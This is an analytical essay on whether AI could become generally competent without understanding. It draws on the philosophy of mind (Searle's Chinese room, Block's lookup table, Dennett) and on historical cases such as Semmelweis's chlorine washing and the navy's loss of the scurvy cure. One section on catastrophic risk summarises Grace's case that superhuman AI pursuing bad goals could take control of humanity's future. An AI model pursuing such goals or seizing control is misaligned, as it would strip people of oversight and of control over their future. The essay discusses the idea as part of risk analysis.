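# Can AI become generally competent without understanding what it produces?

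## The question and the argument

People often succeed with methods whose workings they misunderstand, and machines may be able to do the same. Suppose a nurse believes that a foul vapour causes infection, and washes wounds with antiseptic to drive the vapour off. The theory is false, but the antiseptic kills bacteria and most of the patients heal. There are real cases like this in the history of medicine. Now suppose an office uses a program that turns the recording of a meeting into a page of notes on what the group decided, who agreed to do what, and by when. A colleague who missed the meeting reads the notes and does the right thing. People dispute whether the program understood anything about budgets or deadlines, but the notes are usable either way. *Human-AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI* (2026) reports the philosopher Luciano Floridi's view that such systems manage text statistically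 and understand nothing of its content.

One argument generalises from cases like these. If an AI system reliably follows methods that work, it could become competent at nearly everything people want done, even if its internal picture of the world stays rough and in places made up. This is a claim about what is possible, so it doesn't imply that anyone will build such a system or that understanding is worthless to those who have it.

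### Language models and agents

The note-taking program is most likely a language model, an AI system that developers train to predict text and usually train further to answer questions and carry out tasks. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) explains how these models work. The model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and returns a probability for every token that might come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. In the first stage of training, developers adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its predictions fit a very large body of text. They then adjust the same weights further, using sample answers and people's ratings of answers, to make the model's replies more helpful.

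An agent is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. A language model becomes part of one when programmers put it in a loop. The surrounding software treats some of the model's outputs as commands (search this database, run that program), carries them out, and adds the results to the model's next input. The model still predicts text at each step, but the loop can do things that the model alone cannot. Lin's example is GeneGPT, in which researchers connected a language model to the online tools of an American biotechnology database. It scored 0.83 on a set of genomics questions, where language models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. Lin stresses that the predictor had not changed. The researchers had given it a way to look things up without teaching it more genetics. So when people ask how competent an AI is, they need to say which system they mean, including its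 tools and instructions.

### Competence, understanding and what goes on inside

In this argument, competence means reliable success at a kind of task, whatever goes on inside the system. Cognitive scientists use the word differently. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that, following Noam Chomsky, they call the underlying capacity "competence" and its expression on a given occasion "performance". A child who understands that other people can hold false beliefs may still fail a test of that understanding because the wording of the question confused her. Competence in this argument is closer to what they call performance, but it has to be reliable, so neither one lucky success nor one failure under odd conditions settles whether a system has it.

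General competence is competence across a very wide range of goals and settings, including ones that are new to the system. Without that last condition the question would be trivial, because a system with enough memorised answers would count as generally competent.

As a working definition, understanding something means knowing why it works well enough to say what would change if conditions changed. The nurse lacks this understanding. Someone who believes in vapours may leave a dirty wound alone if it doesn't smell, while someone who knows about bacteria will still wash it. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether understanding requires more than this. John Searle imagined a person who answers questions in Chinese by following instructions and understands none of it. Language Log's *Searle's "Chinese room" and the enigma of understanding* retells the story. Daniel Dennett argues that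 "competence without comprehension" is common in nature.

Lin uses "understanding" more broadly. Lin says current models have substantial "functional understanding", roughly the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, but lack the embodied and experienced understanding that people have. This is a sensible description of what the models do, but it would be a poor definition here. Using information well across tasks is most of what competence is, so competence without understanding would be nearly a contradiction in terms.

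An internal representation is a state inside a system, such as a remembered map of a town, that stands for something in the world and guides what the system does. *Representation in large language models* (2025) uses the example of a navigator, Maha, who can find her way well or badly whether or not she has a map. How well a system performs is therefore weak evidence about what is inside it.

A world model is more specific. It is information inside an agent that the agent can use to predict how its surroundings will respond to its actions. Some researchers require a lot of a world model. *AI and World Models* (2026), which considers world models as a way to control AI, calls for a stable model of the physical world and models of the social and mental worlds. A note-taking program could presumably work with much less, since it has to keep track of who promised what but doesn't have to predict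 the effects of its actions.

Confabulation, finally, is a sincere-seeming but invented account, of the world or of one's own reasoning, that fills a gap in knowledge. Lin mentions the American court case *Mata v. Avianca*, which exposed citations of legal cases that an AI had made up. Those citations spoiled the work because they were part of the product. The nurse's vapour theory does less damage because the nurse would do much the same thing under either theory. A system can therefore work well with made-up representations only as long as the made-up part doesn't reach the result, or something catches it on the way.

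### Four premises

Reconstructed from the two examples, the argument runs as follows.

1. A method can reach a practical goal even if its user's account of why it works is rough or false.
2. The representations that guide the method need only be good enough for the goal.
3. Where steps fail, checking and repetition can make the whole reliable.
4. Working methods for enough goals, new ones included, amount to general competence.

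Here, a method works if it is repeatable and usually reaches its goal, whether or not its user knows why. If all four premises hold, an AI could become generally competent with rough or partly invented representations and without understanding what it produces.

Premise 1 is hard to deny as stated, since one real case is enough to establish it. It is less clear what such cases show, because false theories may succeed only through the parts of them that are true. The nurse is wrong about the vapour but right that something invisible causes infection and that washing removes it. Perhaps every success of this sort depends on some real insight. The premise would still hold, since it allows for rough accounts as well as false ones, but there would be less reason to hope that competence is possible without any understanding.

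*Representation in large language models* gives an example of what "good enough" can look like in practice. In 2019, researchers found that BERT, an early language model, relied on shortcuts when it judged whether one sentence follows from another. One shortcut was to accept any conclusion made up of words from the original sentence. This correctly accepts "the lawyer slept on the train, so the lawyer slept", but it also accepts "the doctor sued the lawyer, so the lawyer sued the doctor". The shortcut therefore works well only in text where such reversals are rare. A critic of premise 2 can argue that a wider range of goals requires greater accuracy, until a representation good enough for everything is simply an accurate one. How quickly the required accuracy rises is partly a mathematical question.

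Premise 3 introduces the checker, which is any test, program or person that accepts or rejects an output independently of the system that produced it. In FunSearch, another of Lin's examples, a language model proposes mathematical constructions and a separate program evaluates them, and together they have discovered new ones. The model can propose many bad constructions as long as the evaluator rejects them. Lin adds that the approach is strongest where explicit criteria exist and weaker where the criteria are vague or contested. Critics focus on this weakness because, for many goals, telling good work from bad takes understanding, so the checker needs the understanding that the system lacks. For example, checking the notes of a meeting requires someone who knows what the meeting was about, so a program can't test them the way it tests a construction.

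The argument depends most on premise 4, and most sceptics attack it. They argue that methods learned in familiar situations fail in unfamiliar ones, so no number of such methods amounts to generality. The AI researcher François Chollet, quoted by Willison (2024), accepts that memorisation is useful across a set of known, fixed scenarios but denies that it can cope with novelty. *At least an equal level of data efficiency*, a contribution to a debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that new situations arise all the time, so a system that handles them badly can't function in the world at all. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the field, is quoted in *Against LLM Reductionism* as blaming the lack of "cognitive models of the world" and concluding that the systems remain easy to break. This weakness is usually called brittleness, a tendency to fail sharply when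 conditions differ slightly from those in which a method was learned.

Roitblat (2025) objects instead that the methods come from people, who structure the problem, design the architecture and supply the training data, leaving the model only simple computations. Roitblat calls this dependence "anthropogenic debt" and concludes that current and foreseeable models cannot reach artificial general intelligence.

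People normally depend on others in this way too. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), compares a Stone Age genius, who may struggle all day to get a pot of water, with an average person of the twenty-first century, who can order drinks from across the oceans. The modern person has no deeper insight into plumbing or shipping, but has inherited methods that other people worked out. This answers only part of Roitblat's point, because humanity as a whole did find those methods, and a system that could only borrow methods could not go beyond the existing ones.

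A defender of premise 4 therefore has to explain how a system without much understanding gets new methods. One answer is that it can use methods for finding methods, such as trying things out, looking things up, asking someone, or breaking a problem into parts that resemble old ones. In *ricraz's Shortform*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo suggests something similar about agents, that simple low-level rules of thumb may combine into high-level agents that pursue goals, with a gradual spectrum between the two. In *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, Thane Ruthenis argues instead that all general intelligence follows a single underlying principle, while conceding that this looks odd at face value, given how messy human thinking is. The disagreement matters for premise 4 because, if generality comes from one principle, a system could collect methods forever and still lack it. There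 may be no sharp line to cross if generality instead comes from rules of thumb working together.

Chollet's remark dates from February 2024 and Roitblat's paper from a year later, and developers have since replaced the models of that time. Claims about what a given model can't do go out of date quickly, but that doesn't affect the logical point that having many methods for old situations is not the same as having a method for new ones.

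### What the answer changes about catastrophic risk

Many people infer from an AI's lack of understanding that it cannot become generally capable, or that it cannot become dangerous. Mind Matters' *Computers Still Do Not “Understand”* (2024), for example, responds to the fears of Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, that artificial brains are getting better than human ones, and argues that the real danger comes from people who merely think that computers are smarter than they are. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) treats confabulation, bias and flattery of users as observable and tractable problems, none of which is evidence of an "alien consciousness" that could make humanity obsolete. Inventing facts is indeed no proof of a superior mind. But none of the four premises is about consciousness, and if they are true, inventing facts doesn't prove that an AI's abilities have a low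 limit either.

One can doubt that AI understands what it produces without drawing this inference. Tech Policy Press' *The Illusion of AGI or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* denies that a language model needs human thoughts to produce its text, but grants that the model can be useful. *Language Models Model Language* (2025) goes further and dismisses the demand, common among linguists, that models show "grounded meaning". It argues that meeting this demand would neither improve the models' command of language nor bring artificial general intelligence any closer.

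The inference to safety also assumes that limited competence means limited harm, and this assumption is weak whether or not the four premises hold. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a system with modest abilities can have large effects if many people use it or if it fills a critical role, and that harm can occur without autonomous action or ill intent. The same model can pose different risks when it answers single questions than when it runs in a continuing loop of planning, action and feedback. Lin likewise warns that calling language models mere parrots understates the risks from unreliability, scale and misuse.

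General competence does matter for the gravest scenarios, in which humanity loses control of its future to AI. Grace sets out the usual case for worry in three steps: superhuman AI systems would probably pursue goals, those goals would probably be bad by human standards, and systems with bad goals could take control of the future. Understanding is not part of any step. The case assumes that someone builds superhuman AI, so an AI's lack of understanding is reassuring only if it makes that less likely. If the four premises hold, it offers no such reassurance. If premise 4 fails, the sceptics have a real reason to worry less about this scenario, though the risks of accidents and misuse remain.

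A system could be competent without being dangerous in Grace's sense. Grace imagines a machine made of a huge number of if-then reflexes that reliably tidies a house or runs someone's social media. It doesn't look for strange new routes to its goal, and Grace would not expect it to pursue the goal reliably in circumstances its designers hadn't covered. The limitation that makes this machine fairly safe therefore also keeps it from being generally competent.

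## What counts as understanding

Grace's machine of if-then reflexes can tidy a house, but few people would say it understands houses. People would disagree more about a machine that also coped when its owner moved the furniture or brought home a baby. Part of that disagreement would be about the word, because "understanding" has at least three meanings.

### Three senses of the word

One sense of "understanding" is a conscious experience of meaning. Someone who reads English has this experience when she sees the word "hamburger", but not when she looks at a script she can't read. Another sense is the grasp of an explanation, as when a doctor knows that washing a wound works because it removes bacteria. A third is the ability to work out what would change if things were different, such as if the wound didn't smell or the antiseptic had run out, and to act on the answer.

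People who can explain how something works can usually also work with it, but some can do only one of these. A student may recite a correct account of how engines work but not know what to do with a real one, while an old mechanic may predict what each adjustment will do without being able to say why. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) find broad agreement among philosophers of knowledge that understanding something means seeing how its parts connect. They add that the most important connections are often explanatory, and that grasping them helps a person cope with new circumstances and predict what would have happened in circumstances that never arose. If so, explanations matter largely because they let people answer what-if questions.

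Whether an AI could become generally competent without understanding depends on what "understanding" means. If understanding is an experience, an AI may well become competent without it, but this tells us little about capability. *The Philosophy of Language Models*, a survey of the field by Millière and Buckner (2026), reports an emerging consensus that current language models are unlikely to be conscious. It also reports that the leading models match or exceed people on tests of graduate-level science, advanced mathematics and programming. Nobody has traced any limits of these systems to a lack of experience.

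If understanding means grasping an explanation, the claim has more content. The nurse's case shows that the claim is true of at least one task, but we don't yet know how many other tasks are like it.

If understanding is the ability to handle what-if questions, the claim that AI can become generally competent without understanding what it produces comes close to contradicting itself. General competence requires succeeding in new situations, so a system has to adapt its actions to the conditions. Choosing the right action looks a lot like answering a what-if question and acting on the answer, so wide enough competence may be the same thing as understanding.

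### Searle's room

The Chinese Room began as an objection to a program, written by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale, that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned, and he storms out without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate the hamburger, but people who are asked say he didn't. Schank's program could give the same answer because it held general information about restaurants. Some people in AI claimed that such a program literally understood the story.

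In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) imagines carrying out a computer program by hand. He sits in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him which Chinese symbols to hand out in response to which others, identifying them only by their shapes. He doesn't know that the people outside call one batch a story, another batch questions, and the symbols he hands out answers. The rules are so good that nobody can tell his answers from a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle concludes that running the program can't be enough to give a computer understanding either, since he does everything the computer does.

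The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* lists six standard replies to Searle's argument. According to the best known, the systems reply, Searle is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book and the scratch paper, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules and work outdoors. Everything in the system would then be in him, and he still wouldn't know that the story was about a hamburger. But this assumes that he would know if something in him understood Chinese, which defenders of the systems reply deny. Searle in turn accuses them of assuming what they need to prove, and the two sides have long been unable to resolve this disagreement.

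Searle's Chinese room argument is strongest if understanding is an experience. His stated topic is "intentionality", the property of being about something, but he argues by asking what it would be like to be the person following the program. The room does much better if the test of understanding is answering what-if questions. If asked in Chinese whether the man in the restaurant story would have paid for a good hamburger, it replies as well as a native speaker, because Searle stipulates that it does. It fails only at acting on its answers. If someone pushes a note under the door saying in Chinese that the building is on fire, the room returns a sensible reply, but Searle stays inside because he can't read the note. Connecting the symbols to a body, as another standard reply to Searle suggests, would let the room act on its answers, and the software that turns a language model into an agent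 makes a similar connection.

In his Chinese room argument, Searle assumes that his program performs perfectly and denies only that this performance amounts to understanding. The argument therefore gives no reason to expect that machines will be limited in what they can do. It is also not evidence that such a program is possible, because Searle assumes that someone could write the rules.

### Block's table of replies

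Searle leaves open what the rule book contains. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block describes a machine that converses only by looking up replies in a list. Programmers write down every conversation that could be typed in an hour and that has sensible replies from one party throughout. The list is finite because only finitely many strings of letters can be typed in an hour. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the judge responds, the machine looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on. Block suggests that the programmers could keep the replies consistent by writing what his Aunt Bertha would say.

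Block's machine would respond sensibly to anything for an hour, but he says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. He compares the machine to a man who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner workings, shows that it lacks intelligence.

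The lookup table is also a problem for any purely behavioural definition of understanding. It answers what-if questions as well as any others, so if right answers were enough, the table would understand, which hardly anyone would accept. A better definition should also require that the answers come from something the system applies across many cases, not from a separate entry for each case.

Nobody could build the table, though. Suppose the judge chooses among only 1,000 sentences at each turn and takes 30 turns. The table then has to cover 1,000³⁰, or 10⁹⁰, conversations, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Doubling the length of the conversation squares the number of conversations the table has to cover.

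This doesn't hurt Block's own argument, because he is attacking a definition of intelligence, and one conceivable counterexample is enough to defeat a definition. But it matters to anyone who wants to use the table as a model of real machines. A real machine with the same range of good replies has to produce them from something vastly smaller than the list, so it has to reuse stored material across many conversations. It can do that only by exploiting patterns that those conversations share. The table is therefore not evidence that a buildable system could be generally competent while grasping no connections at all.

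A system that can actually be built might still have wide competence without understanding. It may rely on shallow patterns, like BERT's word-matching shortcut, and enough of these might let it handle many tasks. Current language models seem to be roughly this kind of system. Millière and Buckner point out that they aren't literally Block's machine, since they produce text that appears nowhere in their training data and can memorise only a limited amount. More careful sceptics argue from the models' brittleness instead.

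### Competence first, comprehension later

Dennett's phrase "competence without comprehension" seems to sum up the argument that AI can become generally competent without understanding what it produces. In *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), he compares a termite mound with Antoni Gaudí's church in Barcelona, which looks similar. Gaudí had drawings and reasons for his design, while the termites build their mound without any of them having a plan of it or knowing what it is for. Another of his examples is computers, which do arithmetic perfectly without knowing what arithmetic is. Dennett thinks that for most of the history of life, competence came first and produced comprehension, the reverse of what people tend to assume.

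The rest of Dennett's view fits the argument less well. He thinks comprehension consists of competences built on one another and comes in degrees, rather than being an extra ingredient that some competent systems have and others lack. *What are large language models doing?* (Frankish, 2024) describes the tower of minds in which Dennett arranges these competences. Creatures on the ground floor have fixed responses that evolution gave them. One floor up, creatures learn by trial and error. Those above them use information about the world to predict the likely consequences of an action before trying it, and those higher still have language and can learn from what others have found out.

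A creature that works out consequences in advance is already answering what-if questions. If comprehension is made of competences like this one, a system that had them all would comprehend, and Dennett's phrase "competence without comprehension" would be true only of its parts. Someone who borrows the phrase without the rest of his view can't cite him in support of the claim that a generally competent system might understand nothing.

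Searle accepts that understanding comes in degrees. He says he understands stories better in English than in French, and better in French than in German. But he insists that a computer's understanding is zero. Dennett's sense of comprehension is more useful for the question of capability, because systems with more or less of it will differ in what they can do, whereas Searle designed his room so that no difference would show in its behavior.

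Examiners have long used oral exams to find such differences. In *Has AI Succeeded?*, Rapaport (2026) recalls that Alan Turing compared his test to an oral exam, which can reveal whether a student really understands something or has learned it "parrot fashion". Rapaport also takes up Dennett's contrast between friendly conversation, which is easy to get through, and aggressive probing. A good examiner changes the problem and asks how the answer changes. Block's table would pass even this exam, but no such table could exist in practice, so passing is still good evidence of understanding.

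People may also get by with partial understanding much of the time. In *What Does It Mean to Understand Language?* (2026), Casto, Fedorenko and colleagues propose that the brain's language areas extract only a shallow meaning from a sentence, based on how people use words. These areas respond as strongly to "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as to a plausible sentence about walking a dog. They suggest that for deeper understanding, the brain has to pass the information to other regions, which build models of minds, objects and places. This is still a hypothesis, and they also propose ways to test it. They think shallow understanding may be enough for exchanging pleasantries with a receptionist. If they are right, some human competence needs very little comprehension, but their examples are easy tasks.

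### When falsehoods help

Many philosophers hold that understanding has to be true to the facts, so a false theory about vapours can't give anyone an understanding of why a wound healed. Beckmann and Queloz work with this view. Catherine Elgin argues against it in *True Enough* (2017), drawing mostly on examples from science, where false claims are common and scientists don't plan to remove them. The ideal gas law, for instance, treats gas molecules as points that don't attract one another. No gas has molecules like that, but a physicist who uses the law to explain why tyre pressure rises on a hot day still understands something about tyres.

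Elgin calls such claims "felicitous falsehoods". They help because they draw attention to features that real gases have and leave out details that make little difference to the problem. They are acceptable when they are true enough, meaning that their departure from the truth doesn't matter for the purpose. The same model would be a bad guide to a gas close to turning into a liquid, because the attraction between molecules then matters a lot.

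A defender of the standard view can reply that the physicist's understanding rests on a true belief that real gases behave approximately as the law describes. This reply is convincing for a physicist who knows where the law fails, but less so for science as a whole, since people have often understood a good deal before anyone knew the limits of their theories. Copernicus wrongly believed that the planets moved in circles, but he still understood the solar system better than those who put the Earth at the center.

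The vapour theory does worse by Elgin's test because it fails on dirty wounds that don't smell. So someone can hold a false belief and still understand a subject, as long as the false part doesn't give wrong answers when conditions change. This supports the argument's premise that rough representations can be good enough, but it also means that a system with such representations might count as understanding its subject fairly well.

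### Recent accounts of language models

Beckmann and Queloz treat understanding as connection and distinguish three tiers of it inside language models. The lowest is *conceptual understanding*, in which a model connects the many ways a thing can appear. For example, a single internal state for the Golden Gate Bridge becomes active whether the text names the bridge or only describes it. *State-of-the-world understanding* connects concepts into facts, such as that the bridge is in San Francisco, and can include keeping track of facts as they change. The highest tier is *principled understanding*, in which a model stops relying on a store of separate facts and instead generates them with a compact procedure.

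Their main example of the highest tier is a small network trained to add numbers as on a clock face, but with 113 positions instead of 12. It first memorised the sums it had seen. Later in training, it developed a procedure that treats numbers as rotations around a circle, and it then solved nearly all the sums it hadn't seen. This one procedure replaces the thousands of entries that a table like Block's would need.

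Having a general procedure for addition doesn't by itself show that the network understands arithmetic. A pocket calculator has one too, and nobody thinks it understands arithmetic. The network found its procedure in training, whereas engineers gave the calculator its own, but that difference doesn't affect what either device can do with its procedure. The network also fails the what-if test, because its procedure is tied to a loop of 113 positions and it can't work out what would change if the loop had 114. Beckmann and Queloz note that such a procedure is frozen once training ends, and they treat the ability to find new principles on the spot as a separate question. Their highest tier therefore involves a real grasp of connections within a fixed domain, but falls short of understanding why the method works.

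They also don't think a model belongs to a single tier. The same model can use a general procedure for one task and a crude shortcut for another, or switch between them within a task. If this is right, "does it understand?" has no single answer for a given model, and people should ask the question about particular tasks.

Frankish considers how language models behave, not how they work inside. He finds understanding hard to define, since it is unclear, for example, whether he understands a sentence about elms and ashes if he can't tell the trees apart. He asks instead what beliefs and desires a language model has. Following Dennett, he counts a system as having a belief if crediting it with that belief is the best way to predict what it will do. He asked ChatGPT questions about where the novelist Balzac was married. Its answers were consistent, including its advice about where a fan should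 travel, and he thinks nobody could have predicted them without assuming that it believed Balzac was married in Berdychiv. By this standard, language models have millions of beliefs. But Frankish finds no reason to credit them with more than one basic desire, which is to play what he calls the chat game by producing replies that are cooperative by the standards of human conversation.

He compares these beliefs to what most people have in mind when they say that quarks have half-integer spin. They will repeat the sentence when asked for a fact about quarks, but could explain almost nothing about it. He says a language model is like the penthouse of Dennett's tower without the lower floors. It has the machinery of explicit reasoning but no needs to reason about, and he thinks work on general AI should start with robots that have their own needs and goals.

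Frankish was writing about chatbots, and his account fits agents less well. An agent that edits a program until the tests pass changes things outside the conversation. Millière and Buckner cite the philosopher Patrick Butlin, who holds that a system is an agent if it can learn to choose outputs that help it reach a goal over several steps. Many systems built on language models arguably qualify, although most get their goals from their designers and so have no desires in a fuller sense. If people can supply the goals, it isn't clear why a system would need its own to be competent.

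Millière and Buckner don't give a verdict on understanding itself, but they reject one quick argument against it. The argument, which they call the "redescription fallacy", is that because developers train a model to predict the next token, predicting tokens is all it does. Knowing the goal that shaped a system doesn't settle what abilities it developed during training. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, likewise object to dismissing the models for having simple training objectives.

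On most other questions, Millière and Buckner find that the answer depends on the definition. A model might have a "world model" in the minimal sense of an internal structure that mirrors its surroundings and guides its behaviour. Some researchers require a structure that the system can also use to simulate possible futures and what would have happened under different conditions. This stricter definition is close to what-if understanding, and there is less evidence that models meet it.

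### The working sense

This report continues to use "understanding" to mean grasping an explanation and being able to answer what-if questions. Block's table doesn't qualify, because it has a separate answer for each question and no grasp of anything that connects them. Understanding comes in degrees and varies by subject, so a system may understand a lot about chess and little about wounds. It can also include falsehoods, as long as they don't make the answers wrong.

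With this definition the argument is no longer self-contradictory, but only because there are two ways to cope with a change. A system can know in advance what the change will do, which takes understanding, or it can try its usual method, notice that it has failed, and try something else. A nurse with no theory could find out that odourless wounds need washing by leaving some unwashed and seeing what happens to the patients. General competence without much understanding would have to rely heavily on this second way, which works only where failures are easy to notice and mild enough to survive.

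The definition doesn't require conscious experience, so a system could understand a great deal in this sense and feel nothing. It also doesn't require whatever Searle has in English and lacks in Chinese, if that is more than the ability to explain, predict and act. Nor does it require caring about the result, so a system may know exactly what would happen if nobody washed the wound and have no preference about whether anyone does.

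## Disinfection and other methods that worked under false theories

In 1847, the doctor Ignaz Semmelweis prevented hundreds of deaths in the maternity wards of the Vienna General Hospital with a disinfectant he had chosen because it removed a smell. Many women there died of childbed fever, an infection that sets in within days of giving birth. His case is a real counterpart to the invented nurse who washes wounds to drive off vapours. It is a good test of premise 1, that a method can work even if its user is wrong about why, because he recorded both his reasoning and his results.

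### Semmelweis and the smell of the morgue

The hospital had two maternity clinics, one where doctors and medical students attended births and one where midwives did. *Dr. Ignaz Phillip Semmelweis* reports that the death rate was three times as high in the doctors' clinic. An official inquiry blamed such things as bad ventilation and dirty linen, according to *Ignaz Philipp Semmelweis and His Times*. But the air can't have differed much, since *Prophylaxis of Epidemic of Puerperal Fever*, a medical notice of 1852, reports that only a thin partition with doors and windows separated the two buildings. Semmelweis tried having women give birth lying on their sides, as they did in the midwives' clinic, but the deaths went on as before.

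In March 1847 Semmelweis's colleague Jakob Kolletschka died after a student's scalpel cut him during an autopsy. *A twenty-first century perspective on concepts of modern epidemiology* describes how Semmelweis got his idea from this death, because Kolletschka's body showed much the same damage as the bodies of the dead mothers. Doctors and medical students went from autopsies to the maternity ward, while the student midwives didn't attend autopsies. Semmelweis concluded that "cadaverous particles" on the doctors' hands were causing the fever. Hands could smell of the morgue for days even after washing with soap. He took the smell as a sign that particles were still there, so he looked for something that would remove it. From mid-May 1847 he made everyone wash in a chlorine solution before touching a patient.

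By Semmelweis's own figures, 11.4 per cent of the women in the doctors' clinic died in 1846, against 2.8 per cent in the midwives' clinic. In April 1847, the last full month before the washing began, about 18 per cent died in the doctors' clinic, and in June about 2 per cent. April was a bad month even for that clinic, so the yearly figures are a fairer comparison, but they also show a large fall, to about 1.3 per cent in both clinics in 1848. Ravel, Pandiyan and Chandran, in *Ignaz Philipp Semmelweis (1818–1865)*, chart his figures for these years and find a marked drop when the washing started.

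Bacteria, especially streptococci, cause most childbed fever, but Semmelweis thought the cause was decaying matter. He was still right that something invisible caused the disease, that hands carried it and that chlorine got rid of it. Those facts matter most when deciding whether and how to wash one's hands.

Semmelweis's mistake about the source of infection led to deaths. In October 1847 the staff began their rounds by examining a woman with a festering cancer of the womb. Because she wasn't a corpse, they washed with only soap before examining the others. Of twelve women then giving birth, eleven died. Semmelweis extended his theory to decaying matter from living patients and had the staff use chlorine between examinations as well. This was better, but streptococci can also live in the throat of a healthy midwife, where nothing decays or smells, so his theory gave nobody a reason to worry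 about her. He attributed some of the remaining deaths to matter that had decayed inside the patient, which he thought doctors could not always prevent.

### Bad air

For most of the nineteenth century, many doctors and officials believed that disease came from miasma, bad air that rose from filth, swamps and sick people. The theory was false, but human waste smells and often carries the microbes that make people ill, so someone who removes the waste to get rid of the smell will often remove the microbes too.

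Edwin Chadwick, who led the campaign for public sanitation in Britain, pressed for drains and sewers because he believed the bad-air theory. In the late 1840s London's sewer authorities, Chadwick among them, began emptying the city's cesspools into the Thames. Houses smelled better, so by that theory the policy was an improvement. But water companies drew drinking water from the same river, and cholera spreads through water. About 14,000 Londoners died in the epidemic of 1848–49, and the sewage probably raised the number.

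In the hot summer of 1858 the river stank so badly that Parliament paid for new sewers to carry the waste well downstream of the city. The smell had persuaded the politicians, but the sewers also protected the drinking water. When cholera returned in 1866, it struck hardest in a part of the East End that the new sewers didn't yet serve. The bad-air theory thus motivated both the flushing and the new sewers. Their effects on health depended on whether the waste ended up in the drinking water, and a person guided by smell had no particular reason to ask about that.

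### Three ways to clean a table

Having a false theory is different from having no theory. Suppose three agents have to disinfect a table with a spray that kills bacteria if it stays wet for five minutes. The recipe follower has instructions to spray, wait five minutes and wipe, but doesn't know why. The smell remover thinks bad smells cause disease and has found that the table smells clean once the spray has dried. The microbiologist knows the spray has to stay in contact with microbes long enough to kill them. Ordinarily, all three disinfect the table.

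| What happens | Recipe follower | Smell remover | Microbiologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| The spray runs out | Stops, unless the instructions name a substitute | Uses anything that removes smells, whether bleach or baking soda | Looks for something else that kills microbes, such as diluted bleach |
| Someone offers perfume | Refuses, because perfume isn't in the instructions | Accepts | Asks what is in it |
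| Someone wipes the spray off after ten seconds | Starts again, if the instructions give the waiting time | Does nothing, if the smell has gone | Sprays again and waits |

The microbiologist asks about the perfume because many perfumes are mostly alcohol, and enough of one might disinfect in an emergency, while a scented oil would be useless. The other two people would treat the two alike.

The recipe follower does better than the smell remover when someone offers a scented oil, although it has no theory. Its instructions contain some of their writer's knowledge, and it has no false belief that could lead it to depart from them. Longer instructions could also list substitutes, but only those the writer had thought of. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* gives a similar example about arrows. People who think hawk feathers work best because hawks fly fast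 will keep needing hawks. Someone who realises that the feathers work because they form a helical shape can twist a turkey's feathers to do the same job.

Knowing about microbes doesn't guarantee success either. A mixture of about 70 per cent alcohol usually kills them better than pure alcohol, because the water helps the alcohol damage their proteins. A person who knows that alcohol kills microbes may still reason that pure alcohol works best. Someone following a recipe that calls for the mixture would avoid this mistake.

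None of the three can see whether the microbes are dead. If they pressed a dish of nutrient jelly against the table and checked it for growth a day or two later, even the smell remover could learn that scented oil doesn't work and which bottles to use, while still believing in bad air.

### How the navy lost the cure for scurvy

The British navy had an effective remedy for scurvy, then made it less effective by changing an ingredient. Scurvy comes from a lack of vitamin C. It makes the gums rot and the legs fail, and it killed huge numbers of sailors on long voyages. In 1747 the naval surgeon James Lind gave six different treatments to six pairs of sick sailors. The two who ate oranges and lemons recovered fastest, and one of them was fit for duty after six days. The navy didn't issue lemon juice regularly until 1795, but doing so sharply reduced scurvy. Harriette Chick reports in *Early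 Investigations of Scurvy and the Antiscorbutic Vitamin* that the naval hospital at Haslar admitted 1,457 scurvy cases in 1780 and two from 1806 to 1810.

Nobody knew about vitamins, and one popular theory was that lemons worked because they were acidic. Lind's own trial should have raised doubts, since the vinegar and dilute sulphuric acid he also gave sailors had no comparable effect. But the BBC's *James Lind* traces the theory to a suggestion by Lind and says it led the Admiralty to try cheaper limes. BlueSci's *Forgotten Knowledge* adds that people thought limes were more acidic than lemons and expected them to work better.

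The acid theory also had some basis in fact. The fruits that worked best were sour, and acid slows the destruction of vitamin C, which is partly why fruit juice keeps its vitamin C better than most cooked vegetables do. But sourness is a poor guide to how much vitamin C a fruit contains. *The relative content of antiscorbutic principle in limes and lemons* (1918) reports that fresh lime juice was about a quarter as potent as fresh lemon juice. Preserved lime juice was useless, in large part because processing often exposed it to air or copper pipes. Heat also destroys the vitamin, and the James Lind Library suggests this is why people who tried juice concentrated by heating saw no benefit.

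The navy switched from lemons to limes around 1860, and for years nothing seemed to go wrong. Scurvy takes four to eight months of bad diet to appear, and steamships were making voyages shorter, so most sailors reached fresh food in time. In 1875 an Arctic expedition left England with plenty of lime juice and suffered badly from scurvy by the end of its first winter. An expedition of 1850 had carried lemon juice and stayed almost free of the disease through two hard years. The Admiralty's inquiry couldn't explain the difference, partly because the navy called both products "lime juice". About forty years later, a researcher explained it after finding the change of fruit in the Admiralty's records.

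Meanwhile, people had reasonably lost faith in lime juice, and some decided that tainted meat caused scurvy. Their evidence came from an expedition in the 1890s. Its sledging party ate fresh bear meat, took no lime juice and stayed healthy, while the crew on the ship ate canned and salted meat with a daily ration of lime juice and fell ill. This was a real clue, because fresh meat contains some vitamin C, but planners misread it and provisioned the British Antarctic expeditions of 1901 and 1910 on the tainted-meat theory. Chick has little doubt that Captain Scott and his companions had scurvy when they died.

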